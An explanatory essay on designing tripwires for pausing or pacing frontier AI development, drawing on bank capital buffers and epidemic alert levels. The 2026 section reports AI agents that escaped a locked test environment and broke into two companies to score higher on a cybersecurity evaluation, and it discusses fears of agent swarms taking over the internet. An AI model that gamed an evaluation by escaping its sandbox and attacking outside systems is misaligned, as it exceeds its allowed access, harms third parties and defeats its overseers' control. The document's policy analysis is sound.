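# Choosing measurable tripwires for pausing AI development: lessons from bank capital buffers and epidemic alert levels

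## Tripwires in banking, epidemics and AI

In public policy, a tripwire is an agreement to take a stated action once a measured quantity passes a stated level. Bank regulators agreed on one in 2010 to make banks build up capital during credit booms. Health authorities used them during the COVID-19 pandemic to tighten and relax restrictions. Since 2023, AI companies and researchers have proposed tripwires for AI. The action could be a pause, which means halting work that makes the most capable models more capable, or pacing, which means slowing that work.

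The indicator is the quantity being measured, such as credit relative to GDP, hospital admissions or a model's score on a test. The threshold is the level of the indicator at which the response is due, and a release rule states when the response ends. The decider, who declares that the indicator has reached the threshold, may be a regulator, a minister or a company's board. If the response is automatic, there is no decider. Proposals often leave one of these parts unspecified.

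People want tripwires for dangers that they can prove only when it is too late to prevent them. Tripwires are needed when acting early means giving something up and the people who must act have reasons to wait. A banker in the sixth year of a boom sees few defaults and good profits. A mayor with half-empty hospitals does not want to close restaurants, and an AI company that holds back a model watches its rivals release theirs. Each can truthfully say that the evidence is still inconclusive. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best when people made it no longer looks best to them when the time comes to act. Decision-makers can guard against this by committing to a response in advance. However, a tripwire can trigger when there is no danger (a false alarm) or fail to trigger before a real one (a miss), and moving the threshold to make one error less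 likely makes the other more likely.

### Bank capital buffers

Suppose a bank has lent out $100 million, $92 million of it from depositors and other creditors and $8 million from its shareholders. The $8 million is the bank's capital. If borrowers default on $5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and depositors can still get everything back. But the bank now has $3 million of capital against $95 million of loans. If regulators require more than that, the quickest way for it to comply is to lend less. When many banks do this at once, sound businesses lose credit too, some of them fail, and the banks' losses grow.

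Regulators would like banks to enter a crisis with capital to spare, and the best time to raise it is during a boom, when profits are high and investors are willing. The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) is extra capital that banks must hold when credit grows too fast and may use when trouble comes. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published the rules in *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). Each country's authority sets the buffer between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. For a bank with $400 billion of such assets, the maximum is $10 billion. The authority announces an increase up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to raise the money, while a cut takes effect at once. According to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer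 (CCyB)* page, a bank that falls short may keep operating but faces limits on what it pays out to shareholders.

The main indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend. Authorities must calculate the gap and take it into account, but they don't have to follow it.

Two other features of the buffer matter for AI. The first is reciprocity. A foreign bank that lends in a country with a raised buffer must hold that buffer against those loans, and its home regulator may require more but not less. The Basel Committee reasoned that without this rule, foreign banks could take over the lending that domestic banks gave up, so the buffer would restrain lending in the country less. The second is that lending continues when the buffer is raised. The Committee's primary aim was to protect banks against the bust, and it called any dampening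 of the boom a side benefit. The buffer is therefore a precedent for making AI development safer while it continues, rather than for pausing it.

The Basel Committee expected countries to use the buffer infrequently, but its *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports that a growing number keep it above zero even when risks look ordinary. In those countries, part of the buffer no longer depends on an indicator.

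### Epidemic alert levels

Epidemic alert levels are public stages of response that each pair a state of the epidemic with a set of measures. The lowest level may require little more than staying at home when ill, while at the highest governments close schools, shops and workplaces. New Zealand announced a four-level system on 21 March 2020, starting at level 2, and was in national lockdown at level 4 four days later. Its cabinet chose the level by judgement. Austin, Texas, came closer to a strict tripwire by linking its five stages to the average daily number of new COVID-19 admissions to local hospitals.

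The argument for acting early in an epidemic is mostly arithmetic. If infections double every five days, they grow about sevenfold during a two-week delay. Most patients who are admitted to hospital arrive a week or more after infection, so even a perfect count of admissions reflects how widely the virus was spreading at least a week earlier.

A lockdown is also much harsher than a capital requirement, and closer to an AI pause, because it stops the risky activity itself, along with many harmless ones. It also gives officials a strong reason to want a public rule for when to lift it.

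### If-then commitments for AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Developers cannot fully predict what a new one will be able to do, so they run evaluations, which are sets of tasks that test for particular abilities, including dangerous ones. If-then commitments specify what developers should do if a model shows a dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model's release or development if it needs time to add them.

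In Karnofsky's worked example, a model could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. Its developer may release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do these things should not release or even store the model, which in practice means pausing further development when warning signs appear. The pause is therefore a fallback, needed only when a model has the dangerous capability and its developer lacks the safeguards.

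Tripwires are appealing partly for political reasons. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who think they will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because the sceptics think it will require little of them beyond some testing.

Karnofsky calls the X a "tripwire capability". This term is narrower than "tripwire" as used here, because it covers the indicator and the threshold but not the response. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) selects capabilities that create a plausible route to harm that would be difficult to block and might open fairly soon. They must carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Their descriptions must also be precise enough to guide the design of a test. Six candidates meet these criteria. Two concern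 chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programmes. Two concern cyberattacks, one concerns mass persuasion, and the last is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

Most evaluations for these capabilities in 2024 were far easier than the real task, so a failing score was reassuring but a passing score was hard to interpret. Karnofsky proposed the "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passes, no practical test remains that could show that it lacks the capability, and the developer should act as though it may well have it.

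By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frontier safety frameworks, policies stating which capabilities call for which safeguards or for a halt, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one. OpenAI's framework ruled out further development of any model whose risk stayed above "high" after safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause as needed, while Google DeepMind said it would either put work on hold or adopt additional protocols. All three have since rewritten these documents. Karnofsky pointed out that none of them had explained how it arrived at its thresholds, but added that waiting for thorough research could have taken years. In banking, the Basel Committee could publish its indicator next to a record of past credit booms and show where it would have given warning, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

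A company that keeps such a promise alone may lose the lead to a competitor. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a way to avoid this. When a frontier model fails an evaluation by showing a sufficiently dangerous capability, its developer would stop training it. Other developers would learn of the result and stop work on similar models. The first developer would then contain and study the model and add safeguards, and everyone would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The pause would also cover releasing the model, access to similar models already on the market, and publishing related research.

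Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, from least to most compulsory: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor shared by all developers, and law. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though respondents could agree with that statement and still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough. Alaga and Schuett did not define a "similar" model or set the threshold for danger, which they called one of the most difficult parts of the scheme. They also noted that antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree among themselves to hold back products. A shared auditor might ease that problem, and a legal duty to pause would ease it further, since companies would be following a rule rather than making an agreement with each other.

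| | Bank capital buffer | Epidemic alert levels | AI if-then commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Credit-to-GDP gap, alongside other financial data | Hospital admissions, case counts | Results of dangerous-capability evaluations |
| Decider | National authority | Cabinet or local health officials | Usually the company itself |
| Response | Up to 2.5% more capital; lending continues | Limits on gatherings, schools and businesses | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
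| Notice given | Up to 12 months for an increase, none for a cut | Hours to days | No standard period |
| How often it has fired | Seldom, by design; more countries now keep it above zero in ordinary times | Repeatedly in many places between 2020 and 2022 | No industry-wide pause so far |

The bottom row probably matters most to someone designing a tripwire. Epidemic waves came months apart, so officials could see the results of a badly set threshold and correct it before the next wave. Bank regulators may wait a decade or more to see how well their thresholds work, and an AI tripwire might have to work the first time.

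### The calls for pacing in 2026

Until 2026 most of this was planning for a distant contingency. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Axios' later *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Either way, OpenAI stopped because something had already gone wrong, which a tripwire is supposed to prevent.

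A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

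*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post in the newsletter thezvi that printed the full text, stressed that the letter was a request to prepare, not a call to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the wording played down the danger. The letter named no indicator or threshold, so people with very different views of when to slow down could all sign it.

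Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet. The essay proposes three steps:

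1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

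Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, in this account, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, replied "Dario is right" (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that fear-mongering and confrontation served no one's interest (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", largely because Amodei also wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The most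 useful comment came from Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States went on limiting China's computing power (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The Basel rules avoid that difficulty by treating domestic and foreign lenders alike, but a pacing agreement lacks that equal treatment if one party believes the agreement would keep it behind.

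Amodei cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answered that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Karpf argues that evaluators who work in a company's offices only as long as the company allows it, and who earn a fraction of what its staff earn, will end up either applying for jobs there or being outmatched. This objection seems right about a purely voluntary scheme, but it is weaker against Amodei's full proposal, which calls on governments to impose the same access on the other frontier companies.

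*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He allowed one exception, saying that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

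## Deciding what the tripwire sets off and what ends it

A designer should decide what the tripwire sets off before choosing an indicator. The response determines how much harm a false alarm does, and therefore how strong the evidence should be before anyone acts. If regulators raise the capital buffer unnecessarily, banks earn a little less and loans cost slightly more, so regulators can act on weak evidence. An unnecessary lockdown closes schools and ruins businesses, so few officials would order one after a single bad week of hospital admissions.

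Suppose a response costs C whether or not the danger is real, and would prevent a share e of the damage L that a real danger would do. Acting is then worthwhile when the probability of danger is greater than C / (e × L). If the danger would do $1 trillion of damage, a long halt that costs $50 billion and prevents half the damage is worth ordering once the probability passes 10%. A brief delay that costs $2 billion but prevents only 1% of the damage is not worth ordering until the probability passes 20%. These figures are invented, but they show that a cheap response justifies a sensitive tripwire only if it also prevents enough of the damage.

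### What each AI response would stop

The bluntest option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the halt by making companies devote all their computing power to running existing models for customers, so users would keep everything they already have. The group sees the halt as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

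A cap on compute for capability research slows progress without stopping it. The menu sets this cap indirectly by requiring a company to reserve minimum shares of its compute for other uses, perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of its safety research. It would gain little from capability work that its rivals can read, so auditors wouldn't need to judge whether a project is really about safety. A later version, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), caps capability research directly, for instance at 15% of compute for a company that starts at 64%. Companies would log what their chips are doing, and an independent auditor would verify the published totals. Work that advances both safety and capabilities would count as capability research.

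A waiting period lets a company train its next model but limits which existing models may help. One option on the menu is to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a shorter wait, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model and could then use that model only for safety testing until the wait ended. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage. Developers could keep training the model during the wait. If the rule also stopped training, annawang argues, they would submit fewer versions for testing, and improved algorithms would pile up unused.

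Blocking a model's release helps prevent misuse by customers but does little about recursive self-improvement, since the company can still use the unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports this power but expects people to dispute the judgements under any procedure, because the science of risk assessment is so immature (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

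The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk that lets the company choose how to stay below it. Outside assessors might require that a company's work carry less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could meet that requirement by switching to safer but less efficient algorithms, a change that a cap on compute would not reward. But a 1% monthly risk compounds to about 11% a year, so even a ceiling that sounds strict could allow a lot of risk.

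### The waiting period and its modelled effects

Amodei's November essay proposes a legally required waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei found it hard to decide which uses of AI to forbid. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, and nobody proposes to ban that, but a model that builds its own successor without human understanding would be dangerous. A waiting period limits how quickly companies can use each model to improve the next, and it avoids having to classify every use of AI as permitted or forbidden.

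Anthropic adopted a 14-day version immediately, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the period over time, and attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure from investors and competitors. The rule applies to every model that advances the frontier, whether or not it is dangerous. Like a capital buffer that stays above zero in ordinary times, it works without anyone having to detect a danger, but its burden must be small enough to bear every time.

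Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explained that the company had decided to require better security and better alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend, than it then had (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company moved staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks on that generation's later training anyway. An outsider would need something like Larsen and Dean's audited compute figures to check this.

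The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay such measures would cause. Its model includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. One milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. Another is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work. The table combines Lifland's median estimates with Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for the cap. The delays to superintelligence come from a separate run of the model, which Gould and Bostock (2026) describe in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

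| Response | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 2 weeks to the Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | 2 months to the Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI; 126 days to superintelligence for a 60-day wait |
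| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year to the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress expected once AI automates its own research |

A 60-day wait can cause a delay of 126 days because it applies again to each new model. The total delay is still modest because researchers keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. The delay to the pretraining run matters even less, since all other research continues. Lifland thinks the model used for these estimates slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay.

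These numbers depend on some assumptions that are generous and others that are contestable. Lifland assumed that the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, but a company might apply it only to major new models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's baseline forecast, which is that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The forecast draws on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

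A single assumption about research judgement can change the forecast more than the whole policy does. In a modified version of the model, ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, assumed that AI would be slow to learn which measured improvements matter in real use, because such lessons are hard to test. Top-Expert-Dominating AI then arrived in February 2029, compared with June 2027 under a learning rate like the one the AI Futures Project uses. That 20-month difference is at least four times the delay from a 60- to 90-day wait, so the ranking of the responses is more reliable than the number of days given for each.

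The main uncertainty about compute limits is how much research depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This result assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. If AI researchers could keep improving algorithms without more compute, limits on compute would achieve much less.

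A cap on the share of compute also weakens over time, because total compute keeps growing. Cutting capability research from 64% to 15% of the total reduces its compute by a factor of about 4.3. If total compute grows by 180% a year, as in ronbodkin's model, capability research has as much compute as before the cut after about 17 months. This may be why elifland and romeo (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026) would ideally combine a cap with a lag on the models used for research. They expect the cap to slow progress immediately and the lag to help more in the long run.

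There may be a way to lower the risk without slowing research much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the danger was smaller to begin with. Cutting capability research as well, under the best such rule tested, lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. But a 51% chance of catastrophe is still very high, and the model lets the regulator delay any capability only until a deadline, so it excludes a long pause by assumption.

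### Whether to pause at all

Amodei argues against a pause partly because companies' leads are small. By his account, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a company that paused for six months could lose its lead. He also argues that a leading company can influence the industry to adopt safer practices, because recruits and customers start asking its competitors for them, and that this influence weakens when the company falls behind.

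*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that slowing down would hurt the United States less than this suggests. The US lead in research may be a few months, but the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading US company has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The US company could then slow its research to little more than half speed without losing ground. Going at full speed also causes delays, and failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If Parrack is right, the US could tolerate a false alarm that only slows research. A complete halt would be riskier, because extra compute doesn't protect a lead if nobody may use it for research.

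Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead would allow, so the pause would mainly buy time and show China that the United States is serious about an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing the race.

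Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that even that is too conditional, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If six more generations of models lead to the point of no return, six waits of 14 days delay that point by 84 days, and only if all progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock's 37 days suggest that even this is too hopeful.

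A company has a strong argument for stopping alone if it is the main source of danger, but a weaker one if rivals would carry on and cause the same disaster. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gave the example of a careful company with an 80% chance of getting through safely and rivals with a 60% chance. If the careful company leaves the race, it makes things worse. Every company that thinks it is the careful one can use this reasoning, which is a good reason to want a tripwire that binds them all.

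Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, rejects the pause for a different reason. A country that halts may have to restart later from a worse position, whereas one that controls its pace can speed up when its defences are good and slow down when its institutions can't keep up. Leicht would prepare limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress is allowed at a time. If nobody prepares these, frightened politicians will take cruder measures, such as shutting down a company or banning new models.

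Uncertain timing is another reason for an adjustable speed. As *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues, nobody knows when the critical period will come. A pause that starts too early happens when safety work achieves little, and it stops people from learning when the critical period will be.

Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. A company that needs six weeks to fix its security can pause on its own, but if the work takes many years, as Lifland expects, no company or country can wait that long without the others. The people who want to stop now have in effect decided that AI has already passed the threshold, so they need a rule for ending the pause but no indicator to start it.

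### Graduated responses

Bank regulators can usually raise capital buffers in steps. The United Kingdom's buffer rose to 0.5% in June 2018 and to 1% that November, and the Bank of England planned to reach 2% in December 2020. Each step was small enough to take without certainty that a crisis was coming.

The World Health Organization (WHO), by contrast, had a single alert level under the International Health Regulations of 2005. Its director-general, advised by a committee of experts, either declared a "public health emergency of international concern" or did not. During the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the committee advised against a declaration three times, partly because it feared that other countries would restrict travel and trade in response. WHO declared the emergency in July 2019, almost a year into the outbreak.

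The same thing happened faster with COVID-19. When the committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, several members thought it too early for such a restrictive and "binary" declaration, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO made the declaration on 30 January, but many governments did little until March, when the director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the Regulations.

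In 2024 WHO's member states amended the Regulations to add a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. It applies when an infectious disease that is already an international emergency is spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require a stronger, coordinated international response. WHO can now raise its alert level further in a situation like that of February 2020, when it had already declared an emergency. But the committee had asked for a lower tier, which the member states discussed and left out, so declaring an emergency in the first place is still as large a step as it was in January 2020.

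The response to an AI tripwire could depend on the type of danger. The same essay on slowing AI progress proposes a hard cap on the compute a company can use for research and development, and a tax below the cap that rises with use. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model escaping control, while the tax is for harms that grow gradually and require time for society to adapt. A separate cap on individual training runs would make the limits harder to evade.

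Responding in steps is too slow for a sudden danger unless the decision-maker can skip steps or move through them within days, as New Zealand did. Decision-makers may also be tempted to take the smallest step and stop there. Anthropic's 14-day wait could be the start of a longer one or the most the company ever does, and it has published no threshold for extending it.

### Ending the response

When COVID-19 reached Europe, bank regulators released their buffers within days. The Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1% to zero on 11 March 2020 and cancelled the planned rise to 2%. Sweden went from 2.5% to zero, and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%. They all used their judgement instead of waiting for the credit-to-GDP gap to close, even though that indicator had helped to build up the buffers. The gap would have been a poor guide to releasing them, because the ratio of credit to GDP rises when GDP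 collapses.

The evidence on whether banks used the freed capital is mixed. They lent heavily that spring, but governments were guaranteeing many of the loans, and most banks stayed well above their requirements throughout. The Basel Committee's 2021 review of the pandemic found that banks with little room above their requirements lent less than others, and economists at the European Central Bank found the same in the euro area. But some studies found more lending where regulators had released the buffer. Banks had reason to be cautious because they didn't know how large their losses would be, investors might penalize them for having little spare capital, and regulators might soon require them to rebuild the buffer. To ease that last worry, the Bank of England said that no increase would take effect before March 2022.

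AI companies would probably do the opposite and use their freedom at once, so a sudden release could undo much of the pause. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if progress can largely catch up with where it would have been. Chips keep arriving during a pause. At 180% growth a year, a company that halts for 12 months comes back with 2.8 times as much compute. A cap that rises at a set rate would spread the catch-up over a longer period.

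The simplest way to end an AI pause is to set an end date. Everyone can check it, and companies can plan around it. But the date arrives whether or not anything has become safer, and a company can spend the pause preparing to race. Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay if its safety and security progress by January is unsatisfactory, though the company itself will decide what counts as satisfactory.

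A safety milestone ties the end of the pause to its purpose. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Nobody has turned "much better" into a test. Companies will pass a test that is too easy without becoming safe, while one that is too hard will make the pause permanent by accident, especially if researchers can learn how to control stronger models only by studying them. A security milestone would be easier to write, since outside experts can check it by trying to break in and steal a model.

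Requiring a finding by outside assessors before a pause ends takes the decision away from the company that wants to resume, but it also moves the pressure onto the assessors. They would have to certify something that no one yet knows how to measure well, while companies lose money every week and the government worries about China. The AI Futures Project warns that a regime based on risk assessments is less robust than simpler limits if the government is malicious or incompetent.

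A designer can combine these by setting a minimum period, requiring an outside finding after it, and then relaxing the limits gradually. The designer also has to decide what happens if the assessors can't agree. WHO's temporary recommendations to governments during an emergency expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. Under that rule, the COVID-19 emergency lasted more than three years, and the experts met 15 times. Companies that want to resume could end an AI pause that expires by default just by blocking its renewal, while opponents of AI could prolong one that continues by default just by blocking the finding that would end it. The default should depend on which mistake would be harder to reverse, which suggests keeping the pause in place for a model that might escape human control.

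## How bank regulators chose the credit-to-GDP gap

Once the Basel Committee had decided that banks should hold more capital during credit booms, it needed a way to recognise a boom in progress. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the organisation of central banks that hosts the Committee, searched the record of past banking crises for a suitable indicator. *Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and colleagues, 2010) compared indicators for individual banks with indicators for the whole banking system. A single bank's figures fluctuate from year to year, so regulators who followed them would repeatedly raise and release buffers. The fullest account of the tests, *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011), therefore covers only system-wide indicators. It came out a year after the Committee had adopted the credit-to-GDP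 gap.

The choice of indicator depended on the buffer's purpose. Drehmann and colleagues, like the Committee, aimed only to protect banks, so a good indicator would be one that rose before banking crises, even if it did not rise before ordinary recessions. Regulators who wanted to smooth the business cycle could have raised the requirement whenever GDP grew quickly, but Drehmann and colleagues thought that economists knew too little about how capital requirements affect lending and output to attempt that.

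### Scoring the candidates

The study used data from 36 countries, starting in 1960 where possible, and covered 49 banking crises. The researchers took the crisis dates mostly from other economists' published lists, supplemented by their own judgement and correspondence with central banks.

The researchers used the signalling method. They picked a threshold for an indicator and counted every quarter in which the indicator was above it as a signal. A signal was correct if a crisis began within the next three years, and otherwise it was a false alarm. A crisis counted as a miss if there had been no signal in the three years before it. They allowed three years because an indicator can show that a banking system is becoming fragile but not when a crisis will begin. They also ignored the first two years of each crisis, when a warning would be no use.

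The researchers compared indicators by their noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of quiet quarters with a false alarm divided by the share of crises caught. A lower ratio is better. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, the credit-to-GDP gap caught 67% of crises and gave false alarms in 11% of quiet quarters, a ratio of 16%. With a threshold of 2 points, it caught 89% of crises, but false alarms rose to 38% of quiet quarters and the ratio to 43%. An indicator can get a very low ratio by signaling only before the few most obvious crises, so the researchers considered only thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of all crises.

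The table shows the best result for nine of the fifteen indicators. The number of crises varies because some data don't go back very far.

| Indicator | Crises tested | Threshold | Crises caught | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 36 | 10 points | 67% | 11% | 16% |
| Credit growth minus GDP growth | 39 | 8 points | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| Property price growth | 25 | 7% | 68% | 20% | 30% |
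| Credit growth | 45 | 12% | 67% | 22% | 33% |
| Share price growth | 28 | 23% | 79% | 27% | 34% |
| Cost of insuring bank debt | 4 | below 0.15% | 75% | 33% | 44% |
| Money supply growth | 40 | 14% | 70% | 37% | 53% |
| GDP growth | 40 | 3.5% | 90% | 54% | 60% |
| Bank profits | 28 | 0.7% of assets | 71% | 57% | 79% |

Bank profits were a poor warning sign because they are healthy in most good years, including the many that don't end in a crisis. Property prices gave useful warnings but tended to fall well before the crisis began, so a buffer tied to them would have shrunk too soon. The cost of insuring bank debt against default stayed low and steady before 2007 and jumped only once the crisis had begun.

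The three-year window favors indicators that switch on and off often. One that signaled at random in 11% of quarters would signal at least once in about 75% of three-year windows, which looks better than the gap's 67%. The gap gains little from this because it moves slowly. It also did reasonably well in a stricter test that counted only signals in the last year before a crisis, catching 61% of crises with false alarms in 13% of quiet quarters. An indicator that signaled at random in 13% of quarters would have caught about 43%.

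Another weakness of the ratio is that it depends on the two-thirds minimum, which reflects how much a regulator minds missing a crisis. Drehmann and Juselius (2012) avoided this in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, a draft on early warning indicators, by looking at every possible threshold. For each one, they plotted the share of crises caught against the false alarm rate, which gives the ROC curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for a useless one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen quarter before a crisis has a higher reading than a randomly chosen quiet one.

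The credit-to-GDP gap scored 0.93 on data covering 27 countries and 25 crises. The debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, scored 0.91. Property prices relative to trend scored 0.80, and GDP growth scored 0.75. For comparison, a common blood test for prostate cancer scores about 0.80.

These scores count a signal as correct if a crisis follows within five years. When Drehmann and Juselius scored each quarter before a crisis separately, GDP growth lost nearly all its predictive value, while the gap scored between 0.75 and 0.84. The debt service ratio reached almost 0.90 just before a crisis but scored lower in earlier quarters. The finished paper, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), likewise ranks the gap first at long horizons and the debt service ratio first at short ones. The long horizon matters more for the buffer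 because banks need time to raise capital.

### From the gap to a buffer

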